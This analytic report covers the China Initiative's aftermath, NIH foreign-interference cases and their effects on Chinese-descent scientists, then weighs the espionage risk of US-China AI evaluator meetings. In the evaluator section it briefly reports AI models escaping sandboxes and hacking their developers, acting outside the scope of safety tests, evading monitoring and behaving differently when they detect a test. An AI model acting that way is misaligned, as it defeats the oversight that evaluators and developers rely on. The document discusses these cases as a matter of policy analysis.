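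Reactions divided largely along party lines. Democrats in the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus welcomed the change, while Senator Marco Rubio said it showed that the administration did not understand the threat from China. Grassley (2022), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Olsen of his "deep concern" at the cancellation. Just Security's *Amid New Trial, End of Chinese Espionage “Initiative” Brings Little Relief* recounts an earlier criticism by Carol Lam, a former US attorney, who argued that the initiative created "perverse incentives" because agents and prosecutors under pressure to bring more China cases might stretch the facts. This could explain some of the failed cases even if no official was prejudiced.

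### Attempts to revive it

In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 for a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department, with much the same purpose as the China Initiative. The Biden administration opposed the bill, and the Senate did not pass it. House appropriators later tried to restore the China Initiative through the 2026 spending legislation, but negotiators left the instruction to do so out of the final agreement.

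Support for a tougher approach remained strong among Republicans. At a June 2026 hearing, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, described an "epic campaign" against the United States that included espionage, hacking, covert influence and talent recruitment, according to Asia Bulletin's *Alarm bell for us*. His main example was a former California mayor who had pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal Chinese agent. Her case is evidence of covert influence in local government, but it has no obvious bearing on whether prosecutors should treat a scientist's undisclosed job as a crime.

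Defense lawyers say much of the initiative has returned, though not under that name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who represented Gang Chen, told an online panel on June 23, 2026, that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0." *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports that Fisher had seen a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Agents had stopped some of his clients at the border and searched the homes of others. Most of the investigations had not led to charges.

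Fisher is well placed to notice a change in his own practice, but he sees only people who hire him, and they may choose him because he defended Chen. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which hosted the panel, campaigns against profiling. Their accounts are credible evidence that investigations have increased, but they cannot establish how many there were nationally or what share of the suspicions were justified.

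The US government has defended individual cases as matters of security. After agents arrested an Indiana University researcher accused of smuggling DNA from *E. coli* bacteria, FBI Director Kash Patel warned of a threat to the economy and food supply, according to a commentary in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*. The commentary calls the material routine and harmless, but its purpose is to condemn American policy, so it is an unreliable source on the danger. A researcher can also break import rules with harmless material.

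The same commentary quotes Fisher as saying that the authorities now rely more on civil suits, canceled visas and questioning at the border, which he considers quieter and more effective than public prosecutions. In a civil suit, the government usually has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, and it can cancel a visa without a trial. Scientists may prefer this to the threat of prison, but these measures produce few of the acquittals and dismissals that Kim, Fang and Li used to look for bias. If Fisher is right, outsiders will find it harder than under the original initiative to tell whether the government is applying a lower standard to Chinese scientists.

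## Effects of the investigations on scientists and collaboration

NIH investigated many more scientists over hidden Chinese ties than the Justice Department charged, mainly by writing to their employers. On August 20, 2018, NIH director Francis Collins sent universities an open letter calling for investigations into foreign influence and undisclosed funding. Later that year, NIH began emailing institutions about specific faculty members. *Pall of Suspicion* (Mervis, 2023) puts the number of institutions at about 100.

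### The NIH inquiries

*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest official figures. By June 12, 2026, NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and had contacted institutions in 273 cases. Of these cases, NIH staff found 135 by noticing discrepancies between grant documents and published work. For example, if the Ohio chemist thanked a Chinese funding agency in a paper but left it off her NIH application, anyone who read both could spot the omission. Institutions reported another 85 cases, and the FBI referred 53. China was the country of concern in 243 of the 273.

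| Finding or consequence | Cases | Share of 273 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed foreign affiliation | 238 | 87% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 197 | 72% |
| Undisclosed talent-program award | 140 | 51% |
| Undisclosed shares, patent or other financial interest | 54 | 20% |
| No violation | 10 | 4% |
| Scientist resigned or lost the job | 122 | 45% |
| Scientist kept the job, but the institution barred them from NIH grants | 57 | 21% |

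Only three of the 273 cases led to a criminal conviction, and about 40 scientists left their jobs for each one convicted. The government recovered, or reached agreements to recover, $39.6 million in 55 cases, 49 of them without the Justice Department.

These figures show that hidden foreign support was much more common than the roughly two dozen prosecutions of academics suggested. Talent programs were only part of the problem, since undisclosed grants turned up more often than undisclosed talent awards. *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (Lauer, 2021) reports that some scientists' misrepresentations led NIH to pay for duplicate projects, a loss to taxpayers that prosecutors seldom established in court.

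The 273 cases are not a random sample of NIH's scientists, because NIH contacted institutions only when it had some reason for suspicion, and it did not contact anyone about most of the 721 people named in allegations. NIH can also find a violation without proving that the scientist meant to deceive anyone, and none of the violations it counts as serious is theft or espionage. The 236 cases with a serious violation amount to less than 0.1 percent of the more than 300,000 researchers and staff NIH supports, though others may have hidden their ties successfully.

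The number of lost jobs is also an unreliable measure of how serious the misconduct was. Universities usually answer NIH's allegations because they hold the grants. Some people told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that a university may put its relationship with a funder ahead of defending an employee. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) reports that, according to NIH officials, scientists could appeal to NIH directly but none had.

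About 74 percent of the scientists in the 273 cases identified as Asian and 19 percent as white. GAO analyzed 657 allegations made through 2024 and found that race was associated with being investigated, even after adjusting for citizenship and the year of the allegation. However, it found no statistically significant racial difference in the share of cases that ended in a serious violation. This is some evidence that NIH did not pursue weaker cases against Asian scientists. It is not conclusive, because GAO counted an allegation as "no violation" if NIH never contacted the institution, so the result depends partly on which institutions NIH chose to contact. The result also does not show whether NIH looked harder for hidden jobs in China than for hidden jobs elsewhere.

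NSF acted against far fewer people. It suspended 24 grants and terminated 16 over foreign affiliations between 2019 and October 2023, according to AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn*.

### What scientists said in a survey

The investigations also frightened scientists who had not been accused of anything. For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, around the time of Charles Lieber's conviction, the dismissal of Gang Chen's case and the end of the China Initiative.

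*Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that 72 percent of survey respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had considered leaving the United States. Among those with federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of this group, 84 percent cited fear of legal liability for mistakes on forms, the most common reason. Yet 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

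The survey's preprint, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), divides the 72 percent into 51 percent who felt unsafe and 21 percent who were unsure. Xie, Lin and colleagues recruited people through scientists' networks rather than at random, and they warn that this may have biased the answers. Scientists who are angry or worried about investigations have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about them. If those who felt unsafe were twice as likely as others to respond, a true share of about 34 percent would produce the survey's 51 percent. The survey could also understate the share, because it missed people who had already left and some frightened scientists may not have trusted an online form.

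The investigations were only one source of fear. When survey respondents were asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent chose government investigations and 65 percent chose anti-Asian hate and violence, which had increased during the pandemic. Considering a move is also common among scientists who answer such polls. In a 2025 *Nature* poll of scientists of all backgrounds, 75 percent of the American respondents were thinking of leaving the country.

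### Papers, citations and grants

Publication records don't depend on who answers a survey. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used them in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* to compare two groups of laboratory heads in the life sciences, NIH's main field. The first group of 35,140 had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group of 78,086 had foreign coauthors in that period but none in China through 2018.

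Jia and colleagues compared how each group's record changed after 2018, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose citations fell 15 percent for scientists with Chinese coauthors and 5 percent for those with coauthors elsewhere. Factors that affected both groups equally, such as newer papers having had less time to collect citations, would explain the 5 percent. Something that affected the first group more would explain the other 10 points or so. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and their trends were similar before 2019.

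Scientists with Chinese coauthors published only about 2 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected after 2018, but citations to their papers fell by about 10 percent. The drop in citations is harder to interpret, because the papers may have been less useful or other scientists may have become less willing to cite them. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that researchers in China began citing American work less after 2016. American scientists with Chinese coauthors may have relied more on readers in China, so some could have lost citations without doing worse research.

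The pandemic is another complication because it closed laboratories and borders in China. Jia and colleagues point out that the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, though papers from 2019 collected many of their citations during it. Their interviews with 12 scientists suggest several ways the investigations did harm. Two of the scientists went years without NIH funding, and one of them nearly had to close a laboratory. Others lost access to equipment, students and collaborators in China, or avoided new projects there in case a reporting mistake got them into trouble.

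Flynn and colleagues found that, relative to similar colleagues, ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive and 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. Their data end in 2019, so the pandemic can't explain the results. The effects began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative and the NIH letters, and extended to researchers without professional ties to China. Flynn and colleagues attribute them mainly to a general sense of hostility, which enforcement may have made worse but did not start.

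*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese coauthors to 13,685 similar scientists who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese coauthors received 17.5 percent less federal funding per year, relative to the others. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the others, a gap of about 200 people.

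The funding gap could mean that agencies rejected these scientists more often or that the scientists applied less. The survey answers about avoiding federal grants make the second explanation plausible, but the grant records cannot confirm it because they contain only successful applications. Li and colleagues also found that many scientists with Chinese coauthors changed research topics, and that those who did so lost less funding. Changing topics did not protect scientists of Asian descent, younger scientists or people in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology.

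Studies have reached different conclusions about the initiative's effect on research in China. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) found that the initiative hurt Chinese research. Flynn and colleagues found little or no fall in output among China-based scientists who had relied on American papers. These findings may both be right, because losing a coauthor is a bigger setback than having less contact with American scientists while still being able to read their papers.

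### Whether the losses were worth it

The investigations were meant to end some of the collaboration that was lost. If the Ohio chemist gave up a hidden job in Wuhan and stopped writing papers with her colleagues there, Jia and colleagues would count the missing papers as a loss, though NIH would reasonably call the outcome a success.

However, cases like hers can explain only a small part of the decline. Even if all 273 NIH cases involved people in Jia and colleagues' first group, they would make up less than 1 percent of that group. The effects were also no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than at others. Most of the harm therefore seems to have fallen on scientists who were never the subject of an NIH letter to a university, many of them in fields with little connection to national security.

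The benefits are harder to measure. Disclosure may have improved, as institutions themselves reported 57 percent of the cases NIH took up from 2020 on, compared with 13 percent in 2018 and 2019. The number of new cases has also fallen since 2019, although NIH could have been looking less or scientists could have become better at avoiding detection. Thorp argues in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that there was "scant evidence" that the illegal activity uncovered was worth the initiative's cost. This is a fair criticism of the prosecutions, but it leaves out any offenses that the investigations deterred.

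Supporters of enforcement have the same difficulty, because nobody has estimated how many secrets it kept in the United States. They would also have to weigh that benefit against the harm of losing scientists. Kai Li, a Princeton computer scientist, told Physics World that losing talent to other countries was itself "causing national security issues."

The United States still benefits from the work of scientists who leave. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines patents that cite the work of people with American doctorates. The American share of those citations falls from 70 to 50 percent when the scientist moves abroad, while the share from the new country rises from 2 to 10 percent.

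### Whether enforcement helped Chinese recruiters

The investigations may have helped China's talent programs recruit by making American jobs less attractive. The main evidence is the departure data that Xie, Lin and colleagues published with their survey. They counted scientists with Chinese surnames who first published at an American institution and later listed a foreign one. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the Stanford brief reports a 75 percent increase after the China Initiative began in 2018.

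The 75 percent increase in departures comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and departures were already rising. If the increase covers 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 people left in 2018. At the earlier rate of growth, 1,700 or 1,800 would have left in 2021, roughly 800 to 900 fewer than actually did. Investigations probably account for some of the difference, but the pandemic and anti-Asian violence may also have contributed.

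The destinations of the scientists who left suggest that jobs in China were also becoming more attractive. China, including Hong Kong, received 48 percent of those who left in 2010 and 67 percent in 2021. The number going there roughly quadrupled, while the number going elsewhere nearly doubled. Fear of the FBI would be a reason to move to any other country, not only China. Among new graduates, Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese scientists became somewhat less likely to stay in the United States after 2016, and that more of them took jobs in other English-speaking countries.

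Rising incomes in China can explain part of the increase. *Catch-Up and Come Home* (Varga, Kollányi and Wachs, 2026) followed more than 270,000 software developers who had moved between countries and found that they returned more often as incomes at home caught up. The rise in India's incomes relative to those in the United States from 2015 to 2025 corresponds to an increase of about 10 percent in the annual rate at which developers return. An effect of that size would explain little of a 75 percent increase, though scientists also care about laboratories, and China's research budgets were growing quickly.

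Departures continued after the initiative ended. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong of CNN counted at least 85 US-based scientists who had joined Chinese institutions full-time since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025. By then the White House was trying to cut research budgets, so these moves are weak evidence of the earlier investigations' effects.

Even a few hundred additional departures could matter to China. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions links one more returnee at a typical Chinese institution to a roughly 17 percent gain in paper quality, judged by citations, among local scientists who never worked with a returnee. Some of that gain may reflect returnees choosing institutions that were already improving.

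In August 2024 NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had had "the unintended consequences of creating a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, in a statement quoted in *Pandora's Box*. This climate probably persuaded some scientists to leave. The evidence that it led them to join talent programs is much weaker, because none of these studies records who had an offer from one. A better test would be to follow the 122 scientists who resigned or lost their jobs after NIH contacted their institutions, and compare them with similar scientists who kept their jobs. NIH's summary does not report where the 122 went.

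## What US and Chinese AI evaluators would discuss and what they know

The US and Chinese governments set up a formal dialogue on AI in 2026, but by early December neither seems to have announced a meeting of AI evaluators or named anyone who would attend one. The description of the participants below is therefore partly an informed guess.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalize it. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), China's commerce ministry said that month's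 trade talks included the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultations. Officials from the two governments had already met once about AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but achieved little.

During Xi's visit to Washington later in September, the two presidents agreed on the dialogue and on a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term.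 The Chinese statement did not use it.

Bessent gave the clearest public sign that evaluators might be involved. In New York on November 10, he said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to the Reuters story in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,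 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement concerns military commanders more than people who test models.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself met in Shenzhen. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which the Chinese business outlet Caixin published five days after the summit, still gave November as the date of the next round. No agenda, list of participants or account of an exchange on testing seems to be public. Officials had not said who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

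### What they might discuss

Exchanging "best practices" could mean swapping public documents or having a long technical discussion about why a particular test failed. Such a discussion carries a greater risk of giving something away, but also a better chance of learning something.

Chinese accounts emphasize incidents more. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations and lists three likely topics for the November talks. The first is a common way of grading risks, including which kinds of model behavior count as a serious loss of control. The second is what each side must report about an incident, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The third is how to include China fully in AI discussions and let more countries be heard. Model testing is not on the list, but officials would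 need evaluators' help to define a serious loss of control.

Abiri argues that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would bring the talks closer to evaluators' daily work.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offered more specific ideas at a Brookings Institution event in October, described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). One was how to test for loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes, for example by evading their monitoring. Another was what to do about models that behave differently once they recognize a test. For instance, an evaluator who gives a model a fake company to run needs to know whether it behaved well because it is safe or because it noticed the company was fake.

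Sheehan also asked how to build sandboxes that can contain these models. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where evaluators can let a model try dangerous things. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of theirs and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 have also acted outside the intended scope of safety tests. Both countries therefore have a practical reason to share what they have learned.

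An American evaluator can safely recommend cutting off a sandbox's internet access and having a separate system watch the model. The more useful lesson is often the exact flaw that let a model out, but sharing it is risky because another company may not have fixed the same flaw yet. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested beginning with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including discussion of what is already public. That would reduce the risk of exposing unfixed flaws, though evaluators might learn little from the first few meetings.

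### Who might attend

The obvious American technical participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to major models before and after release. Since then, the Trump administration has introduced a pre-release review that the German Marshall Fund describes as voluntary in name only.

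CAISI might still have few seats, or none. The Treasury leads the talks for the United States, and China's commerce ministry treats the AI dialogue as part of its trade consultations, so trade officials and diplomats could make up most of both delegations. Other possible participants include the National Security Agency, which works on AI security, and the Energy Department, whose laboratories can judge whether a model contains too much information about nuclear weapons. Specialists from these two agencies may know classified information that a typical company evaluator does not.

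Company employees usually know the most about unreleased models, but they may not take part in the discussions. Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as a missing element of the planned alert system. Independent evaluators could also take part. METR, a nonprofit in California, has tested models from several leading companies, mainly for their ability to carry out long tasks on their own.

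China has no exact counterpart to CAISI. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes. It began as a network rather than a single testing laboratory, and its members include Tsinghua University, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The Shanghai laboratory has published tests of advanced models for dangerous abilities. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that worked with the laboratory on a framework for managing such risks, has weaker ties to the government.

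CAICT tests AI products and belongs to the industry ministry, which also oversees the Qiming talent program. The ministry is huge and also regulates telephone networks and car factories, so this link does not make CAICT's engineers recruiters. But a Chinese tester who met a talented American could easily find someone to offer that person money.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, could also send officials. It requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, and much of that assessment concerns political and social content. Its staff may have less to say about sandboxes than researchers in Shanghai do.

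Most of these Chinese bodies are part of the state or depend on it for funding. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. The law applies equally to a Party official and a graduate student who only wants to discuss test design, so it doesn't help identify which of them, if either, is working with the Ministry of State Security.

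### What an evaluator knows

An evaluator at CAISI might receive a new model from an American company a few weeks before its release. She gives it hacking exercises and questions about dangerous biology, then tries to get around the safeguards meant to make it refuse. She reports her findings to the company, which fixes what it can. She probably uses the model over a network connection, so she has no copy that someone could steal.

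She does have early test results. A rival developer would like to know how capable the next American model is, and an intelligence service how well it hacks. Much of this information loses its value when the company releases the model, because anyone with an account can then test it. The narrow gap between the two countries' models also limits what a rival could do with a few weeks' notice. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. But benchmark scores may miss the hacking abilities that an intelligence service cares about.

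Knowledge of weaknesses in safeguards is more dangerous to leak. In 2025 CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using, and CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day and later described them publicly. Until the fix, CAISI's researchers knew something a spy would have paid well for. Other weaknesses last much longer, because a company may have no good way to stop a clever sequence of prompts without also blocking honest users.

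Private test sets can stay valuable for years. Evaluators keep the questions secret because a developer who had them could train a model on the answers, which would make the model's score a poor measure of its ability. Some questions are also sensitive in themselves, because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains hints about the hardest steps.

She may also learn how companies protect their models. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. China called the accusation "groundless," Lim and Kok report. A firm that wanted to distill an American model would benefit from knowing which patterns of use make the company that owns it suspicious. An evaluator who has helped test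 those defenses might know, though many evaluators would not.

Finally, she knows which of her colleagues handle the private biology questions, who is about to resign and who is angry with the director. An intelligence service can find many of their names on LinkedIn, but not these details. She could also interest an intelligence service for reasons unrelated to testing, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to AsiaOne. One of Dickson Yeo's handlers asked about both the department and AI well before CAISI existed.

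Much of the rest is already public. Leading American companies publish long documents about their new models, including results of tests for dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute releases its evaluation software for free. In 2025, CAISI published a detailed comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, which Chinese developers could read to learn about their models' weaknesses. An American delegate could discuss test design at length without revealing anything new. The secrets are mostly details, such as which unreleased model failed which test and how.

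### Pay

No Chinese offer to an AI evaluator seems to be public. The Chinese figures below come from programs for scientists and chip engineers, and from recruiters posing as consulting firms.

| Source of money | Payment | Type of arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Most US federal jobs | Up to about $195,000 a year in 2025 | Ordinary employment |
| OpenAI's head of preparedness, advertised in late 2025 | $555,000 a year plus shares | Ordinary employment |
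| Thousand Talents Plan, full-time track | About 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000), once | Open hiring |
| Qiming | Usually 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–$700,000), once | Open hiring, or a hidden job if the recruit conceals it |
| NSF's example contract, probably with a Chinese institution | $50,000 a month for up to nine months' work a year | Part-time job, lawful or hidden |
| Fake consulting firms | A few hundred to several thousand dollars per report | Intelligence recruitment |

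The head of preparedness leads OpenAI's work on dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, so ordinary evaluators there presumably earn less. The gap with government pay is still large. A Qiming bonus would equal about two to three and a half years of the highest ordinary federal salary, but only about nine to fifteen months of the head of preparedness's salary, excluding shares.

An underpaid government evaluator who wants more money can therefore join an American AI company, which is legal and easier than moving to Shenzhen because she doesn't have to leave her friends. She can't take a second job through a Chinese talent program while she works for CAISI, because federal staff are banned from joining one. To recruit an evaluator already at a leading company, a Chinese employer would probably have to offer something besides money, such as her own laboratory or a return home.

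Covert payments appeal to people who can't get hired for a well-paid job elsewhere or who need money quickly. Kevin Mallory received $25,000, much less than a former CIA officer could earn honestly in a year. A secret payment also lets an evaluator keep the job that makes her information worth buying.

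## How far the earlier evidence applies to meetings of AI evaluators

The security objection to meetings between American and Chinese AI evaluators runs roughly as follows:

1. China wants people with this expertise.
2. Meetings let its recruiters identify such people and learn what they are like.
3. Some of those people are open to recruitment.
4. Losing what they know would do serious harm.
5. Therefore, the meetings add a material risk.

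The premises are all plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. If recruiters could find and win over the same evaluators online, every premise would still be true, but canceling the meetings would protect nobody. The conclusion depends on how much risk attending adds. The records of scientists, engineers and former officials support the premises to varying degrees but contain little evidence about this added risk.

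### China's interest in evaluators

American officials have said for years that China wants AI experts. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists AI first among the fields in which China tries to recruit American specialists. When Christopher Wray ran the FBI, an unnamed official there called talent "one of the most desirable aspects in the AI supply chain," The Record reported. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies," which develop the most advanced models.

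These statements concern AI experts in general. A Chinese company that wants to catch up would probably rather hire someone who builds models than someone who tests them, and China has capable testers of its own. An intelligence service has better reasons to want an American evaluator, who may know about unfixed flaws and the hacking abilities of unreleased models. Open hiring is much more common than espionage among scientists generally, but this may not be true of evaluators.

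### What a recruiter learns from a meeting

A recruiter can already find most evaluators through their papers and LinkedIn profiles. A delegation list might add a few government testers who publish little, but a recruiter could find the other names in a morning of searching.

Character is harder to research remotely than expertise. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that a seemingly routine conversation can be a way to judge whether someone might agree to spy. An evaluator's papers show that she understands sandboxes, but over dinner she might let slip that her director ignores her advice or that she is paying for a parent's care.

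A meeting also gives people a pretext for later contact. An evaluator would probably ignore a message about model testing from a stranger, but she would feel rude ignoring one from a tester from Shanghai who had sat beside her for two days and now had a question about her talk. Her reply would start a private correspondence whether or not the question was sincere.

There is some evidence that suspicious contacts are concentrated at professional events. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at companies with classified contracts, found that 9 percent of the suspicious contacts those companies reported in fiscal year 2019 took place at conferences, conventions and trade shows (DCSA 2021, a leaflet for the companies' staff). Employees spend very little of the year at such events. If the average were two of 240 working days, which is only a guess, suspicious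 contacts would be more than ten times as frequent on those days as on others. The figure counts contacts rather than recruits, covers all countries and includes commercial rivals seeking product details.

Online recruitment has grown since then. *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that Rozhavsky, the FBI's counterintelligence chief, said virtual methods have largely replaced "spy movie" tactics. A meeting therefore probably adds little risk for most targets. But fake job advertisements mainly reach people who want work or extra money. A well-paid evaluator at a leading AI company has no reason to answer an advertisement offering $500 for a report, so a personal introduction could increase her risk more than it would for a policy analyst who has just lost a government job.

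The Ministry of State Security might not need a cover story, because Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists it among the Chinese bodies with a stake in the AI talks, alongside the internet regulator and the industry ministry. One of its officers could join the delegation for a legitimate reason or question the Chinese testers after they returned home. The American list includes the National Security Agency, and US intelligence agencies would presumably want to hear from returning delegates too.

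How much each side learns also depends on whom the other side sends. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts and China sent foreign policy experts who wanted to discuss export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If that happened again, Chinese officials would get a close look at American evaluators, but the evaluators would not meet their Chinese counterparts.

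### Government, company and independent evaluators

A recruiter could win over a few people in any large group, and Kevin Mallory was won over despite his CIA training. But AI evaluators differ from people like Mallory in what might tempt them and in who would notice.

A government evaluator earns less than she could in industry, but her agency has a security office and clear rules. She may be more exposed after she leaves, because she would still remember the private test questions but would no longer have a security office to consult. Fake recruiters also pursue former federal employees who may be looking for a job, according to the American Hospital Association's *Agencies issue guidance on navigating deceptive online recruitment*.

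Company evaluators probably know more about unreleased models, and a few thousand dollars would mean less to them. They also get less help from the government. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the July hearing that private companies are now important counterintelligence targets. Defense One reported that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect American AI but has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology. Federal rules require institutions cleared for classified work to report suspicious contacts. An evaluator at a company without such clearance may have to report a suspicious contact only if her employer asks her to.

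Independent evaluators may test models from several companies. They usually have a smaller security staff and earn less than the companies pay. Their access is often temporary, which limits what they could pass on over time.

Money may not be the only motive. An evaluator who fears an AI catastrophe could believe that telling a Chinese tester about a dangerous flaw would make everyone safer, and a recruiter could encourage that belief without offering her anything. This is conjecture, since Zheng and Mallory both took payment, as did Yeo's American contacts. The evaluator might also tell an honest Chinese scientist about the flaw for the same reason, which would break her employer's rules but not make her anyone's agent.

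### How serious the loss would be

The harm would depend largely on how long a recruited evaluator kept her job. A single leak of early test results might do little harm, but someone who passed on each new flaw before the company fixed it could do serious damage for years.

Leaked tests can be harmful too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of whether a model can conduct cyberattacks could also help someone train a model to conduct them. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, is discussing ordinary technical cooperation here, not spying. An evaluator could give away a dangerous test in a presentation her government had approved, and efforts to catch recruits would not prevent that.

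### An official meeting and the known cases

The known espionage cases looked quite different from an official meeting. Evaluators do not seem to have met under the new dialogue, so the column below for such a meeting describes what would be normal.

| | Official meeting | Zheng, Mallory and Yeo | Fake online jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A few days, perhaps repeated | From about three months (Mallory) to more than four years (Yeo) | Open-ended, one report after another |
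| Payment | None from the other side, apart from hospitality | $3,500 for Zheng, $25,000 for Mallory, money for Yeo's reports | A few hundred to several thousand dollars per report |
| Privacy | Colleagues in the room | Private meals, hotel rooms, a special phone | Video calls, then encrypted apps |
| Disclosure | The employer knows and approves | Zheng did not tell GE about the invitation; Mallory worked for himself | None, unless the applicant reports it |
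| Follow-up | Through official channels | More invitations and more sensitive requests | Requests for more privileged information |

According to the Five Eyes bulletin, payments for online reports often come from the account of someone the recruit has never met. Such a payment would be hard to explain as part of a diplomatic exchange.

An official meeting itself has few of the features that made the approaches in the known cases work, but contact between participants afterward could have them. If a Chinese delegate later offered an evaluator $3,000 and a plane ticket to give a lecture in Nanjing, and she accepted without telling her employer, her position would be close to David Zheng's in the spring of 2017. The meeting would have played the same role as the LinkedIn message that began his case, and would probably have been more persuasive.

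### Why a clean record proves little

Supporters of the talks might point out that no American evaluator is known to have become a spy after meeting Chinese counterparts, but such meetings have a short history. According to a column reprinted by Jewish World Review, Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen unofficial or semi-official AI discussions since 2023.

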